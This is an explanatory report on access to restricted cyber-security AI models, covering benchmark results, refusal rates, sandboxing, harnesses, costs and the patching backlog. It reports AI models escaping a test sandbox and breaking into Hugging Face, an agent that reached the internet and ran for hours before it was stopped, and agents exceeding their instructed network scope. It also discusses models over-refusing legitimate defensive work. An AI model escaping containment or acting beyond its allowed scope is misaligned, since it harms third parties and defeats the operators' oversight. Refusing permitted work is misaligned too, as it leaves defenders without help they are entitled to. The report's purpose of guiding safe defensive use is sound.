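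The 32.1% is easier to interpret alongside the November scores. On this test, a new generation of models added more than special training did. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI sells widely, beat the previous generation's restricted model by ten percentage points, while GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra by only six.

An outside test supports this. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, worked with OpenAI on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges using real software and devices. The challenges contain no planted flaws, and some require the model to discover a new one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group. According to Riley, Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber broadly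 comparable to Astra but stronger on long tasks with many steps.

OpenAI was more positive and said GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most cyber tasks. In one of its most striking results, GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, against 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same research harness. But Sol is a generation older, so the gap reflects both general progress and the Cyber training. A buyer choosing between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra cannot tell how much each contributed.

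Special training can also make a model worse at some things. In August OpenAI compared GPT-5.6-Cyber with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Cyber model was better at ExploitGym and at finding new flaws and judging how serious they were. Sol was better at finding flaws in a project and reporting them well. OpenAI attributed this to the Cyber model's reports, which were sometimes short and less detailed. Sol also scored higher on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's V8 engine, when each model had up to 300 turns per problem. The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. A team that mostly sends bug reports to developers might reasonably have preferred the ordinary model.

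### How often the safeguards stop defenders

The gap in refusals is far larger than the gap on any ability test. For its August comparison, OpenAI collected requests for advanced work, such as linking several exploits or gaining administrator rights on a machine. GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out only 57.3% of them. Security researchers complained about its persistent refusals, and OpenAI trained the next version to refuse less.

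OpenAI chose requests that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so the 1.5% for ordinary Sol doesn't show that it would refuse nearly everything a security team asks. The test also counted any response, whether or not it worked. The setting seems to matter a great deal too. Even with Blue access, Sol refused nearly all of these requests, yet it came out ahead on ExploitBench, where the whole task is to write an exploit.

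Defenders met refusals from other companies' models as well, and Axios reported in August that many were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models. The makers accept that some of these refusals are mistakes. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that it had tuned the safeguards to be stricter than ideal. In October, it wrote in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its general-access models "block most cyber work".

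A refusal does the most damage during a live incident. A team investigating a break-in may need to give the model the intruder's program and ask what it does, how it spreads and what it can reach. A classifier can easily mistake those questions for an attacker's. The lower tiers at both companies cover such work, but even Anthropic's two-day target for answering applications is a long wait with an intruder in the network. A team that expects to use a model in an emergency should apply beforehand and test it on the records of an old incident to see whether it refuses any requests.

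### Getting by without admission

Mozilla advises other software makers to start with whatever model they can get. Before it had Mythos Preview, it had used models on general sale to find serious bugs, including previously unknown flaws that involved several of Firefox's processes at once. In its basic instruction, Mozilla told the model that there was a bug in a particular part of the code and asked it to find the bug and build a test that triggers it.

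Letting the model test its findings made much of the difference. In earlier experiments, Mozilla asked models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read risky code and report problems, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical. With the newer harness, the model runs its test and drops any suspected problem it cannot reproduce. A team that builds such a system around a general-access model can later switch to a restricted one with little extra work, as Mozilla did.

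This method may be harder to copy now, because Anthropic's newer general-access models have safeguards that block cyber requests, which Opus 4.6 did not have. A team using Fable 5.2 may find that the model reviews the team's code but stops when asked for a test that triggers a memory error. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's safeguards made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5. Opus 5 may therefore be more useful for some security work, even though it is a less capable model.

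Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, gives some idea of what an ordinary company can achieve. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Opus 4.7, a general-access model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. This figure counts flaws that customers fixed, so it is better evidence than a count of warnings. However, Anthropic did not say how serious the flaws were, how many companies took part, or how many false alarms they sorted through. It also did not run Mythos Preview on the same code, so nobody knows what Opus 4.7 missed. Anthropic believed in May that general-access models could find large numbers of flaws but not the most sophisticated ones.

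An Enterprise customer that only wants to find and fix flaws in its code has less reason to seek its own access to a Mythos model now that the product runs on one. OpenAI has a similar tool, Codex Security, which works out how someone might attack a program, checks suspected flaws in an isolated environment and proposes patches for a person to review. Volunteers have a free option in OSS Scanner, which Anthropic (2026) launched in October to offer open-source projects regular scans by its strongest models.

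An open-weight model is a possible fallback for a team when a maker refuses a request or withdraws access. The team can run it on its own systems, so its confidential logs stay there and the maker cannot cut it off. Anthropic, for example, temporarily suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after launching them in June, and paying customers and vetted partners both lost access.

Open-weight models are a limited fallback. The best ones are less capable than the best closed models, and the team needs suitable hardware and somebody who can run them. Some also refuse security requests until somebody retrains them. An open-weight model is probably most useful for jobs that a closed model is more likely to refuse than to get wrong, such as explaining a piece of malicious code or sorting through an intruder's commands, but it is a poor substitute in a search for subtle flaws. A harness that runs every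 test would at least keep a weaker model's wrong guesses from taking up much staff time.

### Which work needs restricted access

Teams can do a lot of defensive work without access to a restricted model. They can use general-access models to review code as they write it, look for common mistakes, write patches, check server settings and find machines that lack updates. These models are capable enough for all of this and usually comply with such requests. A company that has never scanned its own code will probably find more flaws than it can fix, so it has more urgent needs than a model that finds still more.

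General-access models are capable of analysing malicious software, investigating break-ins and proving that reported flaws are real, but their safeguards often get in the way. Defense Access or Daybreak Blue usually gives enough permission for these other defensive jobs. In May OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 with its lower level of trusted access could handle the vast majority of legitimate defensive work, and advised teams to seek more access only if they still met refusals. OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to steer customers away from its specialised model, which makes the advice more believable.

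Penetration testers and red teams need the upper tiers because a general-access model can help them plan a test or write up the results, but will refuse much of the testing itself.

The case for a specially trained model is strongest for researchers who spend days on a single difficult target. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said in OpenAI's launch announcement that GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished work in under a day that earlier models had not solved after weeks of intermittent effort. He did not compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Cyber's advantage on long tasks suggests that it would also offer these researchers some advantage over Astra, though neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's tests.

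## What must an organisation have in place before it can use one?

Nik Kale, an engineer who contributes to AI security standards, argued in TechRadar in June 2026 that a maker's approval does not show that a customer can use a restricted model safely. The maker decides who gets access, but the customer decides what to connect the model to, which could include the customer's own source code, logs, list of known weaknesses and security tools. Kale thinks many companies overlook this and judge such models as they would an ordinary scanner, by accuracy, price and supported programming languages.

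Kale proposes an acceptance test of five yes-or-no questions. If the answer to any of them is no, the company should not yet connect the model to real systems:

- Can the company trace every route into the model's environment, including those that contractors and the vendor's support staff use?
- Does it know exactly which code, prompts, logs and findings leave its own network?
- Does a separate system have to approve anything the model does beyond reading and analysing?
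- Can the company cut off access within a set time and keep the evidence?
- Can one named person order that without calling a committee together?

The more a model is allowed to do, the stricter the controls need to be. Kale separates four levels: observing, analysing, recommending and acting. A model that only reads a copy of the code can leak information but cannot break anything. Once it recommends changes, a person has to check them. Once it can run scanners or change settings, the organisation also needs limits on the possible damage and a way to undo each action. A first trial limited to observing and analysing can therefore start with fairly light controls.

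Kale's article is an opinion piece and gives no data on how often companies get this wrong. The makers' admission conditions, which have become stricter since June, help with the first question on Kale's list but leave most of the other four to the customer.

### OpenAI's onboarding sequence

For a company joining Daybreak, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* gives roughly this order:

1. The company submits an intake form and verifies its business. OpenAI then decides which tier it may use.
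2. The company confirms which users, models and workspaces the approval covers.
3. An administrator switches Daybreak on for those users, or for one project in the API.
4. The team uses an API key from that project. A key from an older project does not carry the new permissions.
5. Somebody runs a test to confirm that the access works.
6. The team names a person to run the first job and a person to review it, then starts with something narrow, such as one repository (the store that holds a program's code and its history).

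For the fifth step, OpenAI suggests a local test with the same React flaw it used in its May demonstration. The test succeeds if the exploit works on the vulnerable version and fails on the patched one. If the model refuses, the cause could be the wrong project, an old key or a safeguard that still applies. OpenAI asks customers to check all their settings before concluding that they lack access.

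Most of these steps concern the account. OpenAI also tells customers to settle data retention before the first job and to keep people involved in serious findings and fixes, but customers decide how to do this.

### An inventory and a threat model

A company needs a list of its repositories, the outside software they depend on, where each program runs and who is responsible for it. Anthropic's *Defending Code Reference Harness* (2026) reports that security teams that worked with the company tended to rank their repositories by exposure to the internet, history of flaws and importance to the business, then scan them in that order. A company without a list will probably scan whatever code is easiest to reach. It may also find a serious flaw in a shared component and be unable to tell which of its products use that component.

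A company can test the list by picking a few of its public web addresses at random and asking someone to name the repository, the version in use and the responsible team for each. If that takes days, the list is not ready. It also has to stay current. OpenAI designed Daybreak to reuse its map of a customer's systems and their owners, so that later scans can focus on what has changed.

The inventory shows where to look, but the AI model also needs a definition of what counts as a flaw. This comes from a threat model, a document that states what the company wants to protect, where outside input enters, and who and what the software trusts. For example, the AI model may report that someone could crash a program by editing its configuration file. If only administrators can edit that file, the company may not consider this a flaw.

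Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026), a guide based on work with security teams, gives two cases that show why a threat model matters. One security chief told Anthropic that the model had "good context of the code, but not good context of us". In the first case, a team found that 40% of the reports on a large project were false positives. The bugs were real and the exploits worked, but the developers had dismissed the reports because the attacks fell outside what the project tried to defend against. In the second, another team found that 90% of the findings were exploitable where a system had a well-defined threat model. The teams and their code were different, so the gap between these figures does not measure the effect of having a threat model. The first case is more informative because the team investigated the cause of the false positives.

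Anthropic suggests having the AI model draft the threat model from the code, the design notes and past flaws, and then interview someone who knows the system. A company can check the result against its old security fixes. The threat model is wrong if it would have ruled out a flaw that the developers thought worth fixing. Old fixes can also help find new bugs. One team turned hundreds of them into short descriptions of typical bugs, then asked the AI model whether each fix was complete and whether the same mistake existed elsewhere. This uncovered three exploitable problems in an hour.

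### Written authority and scope

Somebody with authority over the target should agree in writing to what the model may do before it attacks anything. The agreement should name the systems, the permitted actions, the dates and the person to call if something goes wrong. Owning the software may not give an organisation enough authority if another company runs the servers. Firms that test for clients should name the permitted systems, and the people who can approve advanced actions, in their contracts and working instructions, as Ticong (2026) recommends in *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*.

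The document protects the company legally and gives the engineers a basis for technical limits. A sentence in the model's instructions is a weak limit. In one of Anthropic's cases, a team told a model that it had no network access when it did, and the model found that it could download from the code-hosting site GitHub. In another, an agent answered a question on a public GitHub page during a scan. Anthropic saw no malice in either case, but a public reply could easily have revealed an unfixed flaw.

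GPT-6 Cyber's training to stay within scope should make such accidents rarer, but a company cannot rely on it alone. Kale wants a separate system with fixed rules to decide which actions go ahead, and Cisco, a member of Project Glasswing, takes the same position in its design for security harnesses. The rules can be simple, such as a list of the addresses the agent may contact. To test them, the team can set up a harmless machine outside the scope, tell the agent to connect to it, and confirm that the network blocks the attempt.

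### An isolated test environment

The sandbox is an environment cut off from the company's real systems, so the model can run dangerous code there without harming them. It also makes the findings more reliable, because the model can test whether a suspected flaw is real, as it did in Mozilla's harness.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from such an environment during a test of how well they could exploit vulnerable software, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). The immediate damage was limited. Hugging Face went to the police before it learned whose models were responsible. OpenAI later said that the models had compromised four services in all (Alspach, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

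The incident implies that a company should expect a strong model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox itself, especially when its task is to break into systems. Ordinary restrictions on internet access may not contain it. Several security specialists told Alspach that tests of the strongest models need air-gapped computers, which have no physical connection to the internet or other systems.

A customer cannot fully follow that advice, because a restricted model runs on its maker's servers and the customer's software has to reach it. The nearest equivalent is a sandbox that can connect only to the model during a scan, through a proxy (a relay that the company controls). Anthropic recommends allowing other network access only while the team installs the software, then saving a copy of the sandbox and removing that access. Each new run starts from the saved copy, so nothing carries over from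 earlier runs.

OpenAI's changes after the incident suggest a second rule, that an organisation should not depend on any single barrier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls under which a break-in at one workload or supporting service should not, by itself, open a path to the internet. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back permanent access rights. A smaller company could apply the rule by blocking traffic both in the sandbox's settings and at a firewall on another machine that the agent cannot reach.

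The strength of the isolation can vary with the task. Anthropic considers a container enough for an agent that reads code, but a container shares the core of its operating system with the host computer. Anthropic advises using a virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer, to run the target and the exploits. The harness that Anthropic shares with security teams will not start its autonomous agents outside a sandbox unless someone deliberately overrides the block.

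Before running the model in a sandbox, an organisation should have people test whether they can get out of it. A tester inside the sandbox can try to reach a public website, an internal server and the company's cloud account, and should repeat this after every change to the setup. OpenAI is automating such tests on its own research systems, using its models to simulate attacks.

A safe sandbox can still give misleading results if it differs too much from the real system. Leaving out a database may hide flaws, and leaving out a firewall produces warnings about attacks that the firewall would stop. One team received a report of a vulnerability that existed only because the agent had downloaded an older version of a library than the one the team used. Specifying every version number in advance prevents this. A company that cannot build a realistic copy can let the model analyse the code without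 running it, but should then allow much more time for checking the results.

### Separate, short-lived credentials

An agent that runs under an engineer's account can do everything the engineer can, including things unrelated to the scan. It should have its own identity, with access to one repository or one test system, and that access should expire when the run ends. Separate credentials also let the company see in its records which actions were the agent's.

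The makers limit how long the keys to their models last, but the customer has to protect the keys to its own systems. Programmers' computers often hold passwords and cloud keys in files that any program on the machine can read. Anthropic tells teams never to make those files available to the agent. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a system for automated agents that follows the same rule. GitHub assumes that an agent will try to read things it should not and misuse the channels it has, so it gives the agent no secrets and checks everything the agent writes before the change takes effect.

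The harness needs a key for the restricted model. The proxy outside the sandbox can hold the key and add it to each request, so the agent never sees it.

To check the arrangement, a tester can search the sandbox for anything that looks like a password and try an expired key to make sure it fails. The team can also leave a fake password there and set an alarm to go off if anyone uses it.

### The harness

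Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of millions of internet applications, has published one of the most detailed accounts of what the software around the model has to do. It ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own repositories in the spring. The year before, in its first attempts at AI vulnerability research, it had told an ordinary coding agent to find vulnerabilities. *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) reports that this produced findings but covered very little of the code. Coding agents pursue one idea at a time, while a search for flaws needs thousands. The model's working memory also filled up too soon. In a repository of 100,000 lines, one session might usefully examine only 0.1% of the places an attacker could try.

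Cloudflare's harness splits the search into eight stages:

1. Recon: an agent reads the repository, describes its parts and the places where outside input enters, and draws up a list of tasks.
2. Hunt: about fifty agents work at once, each looking for one type of attack in one area. They can write and run code to test their suspicions.
3. Validate: a separate agent with different instructions tries to disprove each finding. It cannot add findings of its own.
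4. Gapfill: agents return to areas that the hunters touched but did not examine thoroughly.
5. Dedupe: the harness merges findings that have the same underlying cause.
6. Trace: when a shared library has a flaw, further agents examine each program that uses the library, to see whether an attacker's input can get that far.
7. Feedback: each reachable flaw leads to new hunting tasks in the programs it affects.
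8. Report: an agent writes up the finding in a fixed format that other software can search.

Cloudflare considers the tracing stage the most important, because a flaw that no attacker can reach is much less urgent. It also found that a model answers better when the harness prompts it separately on whether the code has a bug and whether anyone outside could reach it.

Cloudflare gives its agents narrow tasks, while Anthropic warns against instructions that are too detailed, because long checklists led models to find fewer new kinds of bug. To reconcile the two, the harness should specify the area and the type of flaw but leave the method to the model.

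The independent check appears to reduce false alarms the most. Across the teams Anthropic worked with, adding an agent that tries to disprove findings roughly halved the rate of non-exploitable ones. When that agent also had to build a working demonstration, the rate fell almost to zero. Anthropic does not give the numbers behind these results. A model may also fail to demonstrate a real flaw, so unproven findings should probably go into a separate list rather than be discarded.

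Refusals can also leave code unchecked. Mythos Preview sometimes declined legitimate work even though it lacked the safeguards of general-access models. In one case it refused to research a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, though the code had not changed. If a harness records a refusal as "nothing found", the company will believe it has checked code that no agent examined. The harness should count refusals separately and send those tasks to a person or another model.

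Organisations can work from Cisco's published design instead of designing all this themselves. Cisco has not released the code, which depends too heavily on its own systems to run elsewhere. Cisco's *Announcing Foundry Security Spec* describes eight core roles for agents, about 130 requirements and eleven principles, each of which Cisco adopted after a failure in its own work. Under the design, a scan is complete once it has covered an agreed minimum of the code and further work finds too little to justify its cost. Cisco gives no detection or error rates, so the design is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of how well such a harness works.

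Anthropic shares a working harness that searches C and C++ programs for memory errors. Teams have to adapt it for anything else, and Anthropic does not maintain the code. Anthropic suggests a schedule that it calls ambitious: a threat model and a simple scan on the first day, a test run on a library with known flaws on the second, three days adapting the harness, and autonomous scanning of the company's own code in the second week. A firm without engineers to spare might do better with Claude Security, where scans cost the same as other use of the model and a person must approve every patch. OpenAI similarly points most new Daybreak customers to its Codex Security plugin.

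Some people argue that the harness matters more than the model. The security training organisation SANS cites researchers who put a mid-range open-weight model into a specially built harness and found ten previously unknown flaws in Chrome. Cloudflare's experience partly supports this. Other leading models in its harness found many of the same bugs as Mythos Preview, but usually stopped before combining them into a working attack. So a good harness with an ordinary model may be enough to find bugs, but proving how serious they are depends more on the model.

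A team can test its harness on an old version of its own code that contains flaws the team has since fixed. If the harness misses most of them, a short list of findings from the current version is weak evidence that the code is safe. The test should use flaws the company never made public, since the model may have learned about public ones in training.

### Logs and a way to stop

The company needs a full record of what the agent received, what it answered and which tools it used, and the agent must not be able to change that record. The team with the wrong library version found its mistake only because an engineer read the transcript of the run. After an accident, the record may be the only way to find out which systems the agent touched. The company can test the record by asking a colleague to explain what happened in one run from the logs alone. Somebody should also try to delete an entry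 using the agent's credentials.

Stopping a run can take longer than people expect. In September an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it (Stan, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, 2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system the company built to track and stop its research models. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. Output also stops if the control system fails.

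The 35 seconds begin only after somebody has decided to stop the work. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, the company aims for its monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. It could therefore take an hour to notice a problem and decide to stop, which is why Kale wants one person to have the authority to act.

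A customer can stop a run in several ways, some faster than others. OpenAI tells administrators to allow up to 15 minutes for changes to an API project's Daybreak settings. If switching access off takes as long as switching it on, the settings page is too slow for an emergency. Cutting the sandbox's connection at the proxy should work almost immediately, and the team can cancel the keys afterwards. The team should rehearse this on a Saturday night and time it from the simulated alarm to the agent's last action.

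### Storing flaws that nobody has fixed

A successful scan produces a list of ways to break into the company, possibly with working exploits. An intruder who found the list would have most of what they needed to break in. But many companies keep bug reports in systems that every developer, and sometimes every contractor, can read.

The company should therefore record unfixed flaws in a restricted system that only the triage team and the people responsible for each fix can open. Access to the exploits should be tighter than access to the descriptions of the flaws, since a developer can often fix a flaw without a working exploit. The company should also decide when to delete the exploits and who may tell customers or other affected firms about the flaws. If a flaw is in somebody else's software, the rules of coordinated disclosure require the company to tell the maker privately.

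Copies of the results also exist outside the company. Kale advises asking the vendor for a diagram showing where it processes and stores the results, how long it keeps them, and who can see them. This is especially important in schemes where members share findings. The security team can test the company's internal access rules by filing a report of an invented flaw and checking who can open it.

### People to check findings, and owners to fix them

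An organisation needs people who understand both attacks and its own systems to triage the reports, which means deciding which are real and how serious they are. Models tend to report something even when the code has no flaw, and Cloudflare found that vague suspicions far outnumbered solid findings. Mythos Preview produced clearer reports than earlier models, but Cloudflare had set its harness to report too much rather than too little. Cloudflare also saw more false alarms in languages such as C and C++, where the programmer manages memory directly.

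Judging severity needs particular care because a model may lack information about other defences. Anthropic suggests having the model establish, before it rates a flaw, whether an attacker can reach the code, what they need first, whether they must log in, and how many people an attack would affect. A flaw that anyone on the internet can use without special conditions starts as high or critical, and one that needs three or more conditions starts as low. A team can check its own consistency by having two people rate the same ten findings and comparing the results.

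When triage is poor, developers stop reading the reports. Several teams told Anthropic that engineers who received many findings, most of them not exploitable, lost trust in the reports and gave up on them.

Each confirmed flaw then needs a named owner with time to repair it. The model can draft the patch, but somebody who knows the program has to take responsibility for that patch. When Cloudflare let the model write patches, a few fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else the code depended on. Another team found that suggested patches were often so restrictive that they cut off connections to other services.

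Anthropic recommends four tests for a patch, starting with the one that takes the least effort. The program has to build, the original exploit has to fail, the existing tests have to pass, and a fresh agent has to try to get around the fix. A company can find out whether it is ready by sending a few old, confirmed flaws to their supposed owners before the first scan. If nobody accepts them, probably nobody will accept new ones either.

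### A first project in numbers

Suppose a mid-sized firm has 80 repositories and chooses the five most important for a first project with Mythos 5.2. Few organisations have published what such work costs, so many of the figures below are assumptions. The estimate of expected findings is based on Cloudflare, which had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, according to Anthropic's May update on Glasswing. Across Cloudflare's fifty or so repositories, that averages about 40 bugs each, including eight rated high or critical.

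| Item | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 240 hours | Assumption: two people for four weeks, at 30 working hours a week each |
| Model use | $15,000 | Mythos 5.2's token prices. Assumption: three scans per repository, each with 100 million input and 5 million output tokens |
| Monitoring by a second model | $3,000 | 20% of model use, which is OpenAI's estimate for its own research systems |
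| Findings to check | 200, of which 40 rated serious | Cloudflare's approximate rate |
| Triage | 560 hours | Assumption: six hours for each serious finding and two for each of the others |
| Serious findings that hold up | 25 | Reviewers confirmed 62% of such ratings in Anthropic's open-source scans |
| Fixing those 25 | 300 hours | Assumption: 12 hours each |
| Staff cost | $110,000 | 1,100 hours. Assumption: $100 an hour |
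| Total | $128,000 | |

On these figures, the model and its monitoring account for about 14% of the total, and triage takes more staff time than anything else. GPT-6 Cyber would cost more, at $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens (TrustList, *GPT-6-Cyber*, 2026). At those prices the same scans would cost $37,500, still well below the cost of staff.

The number of tokens is the weakest assumption. AISI's December attack runs with GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168 each, so $1,000 for a scan is not obviously too low. But a harness that runs fifty agents at once could use far more. At ten times the assumed number of tokens, the model and monitoring would cost $180,000, more than the staff. The firm should scan one repository first, with a spending limit, and use the actual cost to plan the other four.

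The rate of findings could be too high or too low. Cloudflare's total may cover different systems from the fifty repositories, and its code is probably larger than the firm's, but security experts have also given it more attention. At ten findings per repository, with the same share of serious ones, triage would take 140 hours instead of 560.

An organisation should scan its code only as fast as its triage staff can check the findings. At the assumed speeds, two people each spending 30 hours a week on triage could check about 21 findings a week, so one repository would take them nearly two weeks. Scanning all five repositories at once would save little time and would create a long list of unchecked flaws that could be stolen.

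The budget also covers only the serious fixes. If nine in ten findings are real, the firm would still have about 155 lesser flaws to fix. At an assumed four hours each, that would take another 620 hours, more than all the triage.

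## Can organisations fix flaws as fast as the models find them?

Models now find flaws much faster than people fix them, and the gap is widest in open-source software. In August 2026 the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain many widely used programs, scanned 230 repositories with Claude Mythos 5 in three days. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026), published in September, describes the fixing as still under way.

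A finding protects nobody until someone installs a fix. Before that, people have to take it through five steps:

1. **Triage.** Somebody reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
2. **Disclosure.** The finder tells the software's maintainers privately.
3. **Patch.** The maintainers write a fix, test it and merge it into the main copy of the code.
4. **Release.** They put the fix into a version that users can download.
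5. **Installation.** Everybody who runs the software updates it.

The second step has a deadline. By convention, the finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch. A flaw found on 1 June would be published on 30 August, or around 30 July if the maintainers released a patch on 15 June. The 90-day limit puts pressure on maintainers who might otherwise ignore a report, and the 45 days give users time to update before attackers can read the details. Anthropic follows this convention, which works better for a maintainer with one or two reports than for one with forty due in the same month.

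### Anthropic's figures for May

On 22 May Anthropic published two separate sets of results from Mythos Preview. The first came from its roughly 50 Glasswing partners, who had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. The second came from Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| High- and critical-severity flaws in open-source software, 22 May | Number |
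|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
| Real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |
| Reported to maintainers | about 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic estimates that the scan found nearly 3,900 real flaws of high or critical severity. The estimate assumes that the share confirmed among checked findings, 62.4%, also applies to the 4,450 unchecked ones (6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870). If reviewers started with the most convincing reports, the true number is lower.

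The largest backlog in May was at triage, where those 4,450 findings had not been independently checked. Anthropic had not yet reported 827 confirmed flaws. About 455 others were with maintainers and had no known patch, so slow patching only partly explains the low number of patches.

The 530 flaws, of which 75 were patched, are only those that Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber divided 75 by 530 and concluded that less than 15% of the serious flaws Glasswing had helped expose were fixed, but that rate leaves out the flaws the partners found. Comparing the 75 patches with the partners' 10,000 flaws would be more misleading, since it would suggest that under 1% were fixed when Mozilla alone had patched 271 flaws in Firefox. Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' flaws had been fixed.

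Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still early in the 90-day period. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably undercounting patches. And the people who fix open-source software were already overloaded before Mythos Preview added to their work.

Anthropic said that serious flaws found by the model took an average of two weeks to patch. That average presumably covers only flaws that had been patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

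### Five months later

By November the first reason no longer explained much. The disclosure dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains covers flaws of every severity, and Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded its May totals, which allows a comparison:

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
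| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number without a patch tripled. By 20 August, the 90 days had run out for the 1,596 reports made by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had been for those reports, about 60% would still have had no known fix.

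Some of the 4,458 may not be flaws that an attacker could use. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and some of these will be false alarms. Maintainers may also decide that a bug is real but not worth fixing, for example because it falls outside their threat model. They had replied to 3,635 reports, leaving more than 1,400 unanswered.

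Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings by November and confirmed 94% as real, though that figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers will not fix. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed flaws through this review process. It attributes the delay to limited capacity, and its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that its teams also consider how many reports a maintainer already has. In November Anthropic lowered some of its totals after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates.

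About 28,000 candidates had been neither reviewed nor sent to a maintainer. Responding to the May figures, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, said that other researchers with AI tools will probably find many of the same flaws while Anthropic works through its list, and that attackers may find them too.

### Why companies fix their own code faster

A company that scans its own code has the authority to change it and pays people to do so. It can move a programmer from other work to the fix, and it doesn't need to correspond privately with strangers. If the software runs on the company's own servers, it can also install the fix itself. Anthropic gave this as a large part of the reason customers of Claude Security patched flaws faster than open-source projects did.

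The partners' releases suggest a similar speed. One Palo Alto Networks release in the spring had over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June, 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Companies usually disclose a flaw in their own product once they have a fix, so the count is indirect evidence that they are fixing flaws as well as finding them, though it does not show how many they had found and left unfixed. But VulnCheck has heard from vendors' security response teams that reports are overwhelming them.

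Open-source maintainers often work unpaid and in their spare time. PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70% of websites, depends on a small number of volunteers, according to *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026). Quintin, who works at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote it in October, days after a PHP emergency in which many websites went down. He argues that companies should contribute money and people.

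Companies depend on open-source maintainers for some fixes, because most commercial software contains open-source components. A bank can repair its own payment program in an afternoon, but if the flaw is in a shared library, it has to wait for the library's maintainers or write and maintain its own fix.

### Maintainers who asked for fewer reports

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic they were severely short of time, and some had asked it to slow down because they needed longer to design patches.

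Better reports still take maintainers a long time to assess. Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, ended the project's cash rewards for reported flaws on 1 February, after a flood of AI-written reports about functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. Later reports were mostly accurate, but there were even more of them. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) said that each one takes hours to days to assess, and that good reports take longer than bad ones. A maintainer can quickly dismiss an invented crash, but must think carefully about whether an attacker could use a real bug. Once Stenberg has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

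Several people often run the same tools on the same code, so maintainers also receive duplicates. Models are still weak at judging whether a bug is a security problem. The newer findings at curl tend to be less serious, so maintainers have to do more assessment for each important fix.

Stenberg also quoted an example from Contrast Security, a security company. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would take 1,780 hours and cost about 400 times as much as the scan. The checking time and cost are calculated rather than recorded from actual work, but half an hour is short by Stenberg's standards.

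The problem extends well beyond curl. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey in which large projects were the worst affected and their maintainers ranked burnout their top concern.

In October GitHub began to limit how many private vulnerability reports one account can file in a day, to a single project and across the site. It has not published the limits. Projects can set their own daily maximum and exempt researchers they trust. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) observes in *GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports* that this controls the number of reports, not their quality. The limits may delay a researcher who has found ten real flaws, but they don't stop someone from reporting one invented flaw.

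### A simple queue

If maintainers receive 100 confirmed flaws a week and can fix 30, the backlog grows by 70 a week and reaches 700 after ten weeks. If they fix flaws in order of arrival, one that comes in at the end of the tenth week will wait more than 23 weeks (700 ÷ 30), well past the 90-day deadline.

| Change | Arrivals per week | Fixes per week | Backlog after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
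| None | 100 | 30 | 700 |
| Models find twice as many flaws | 200 | 30 | 1,700 |
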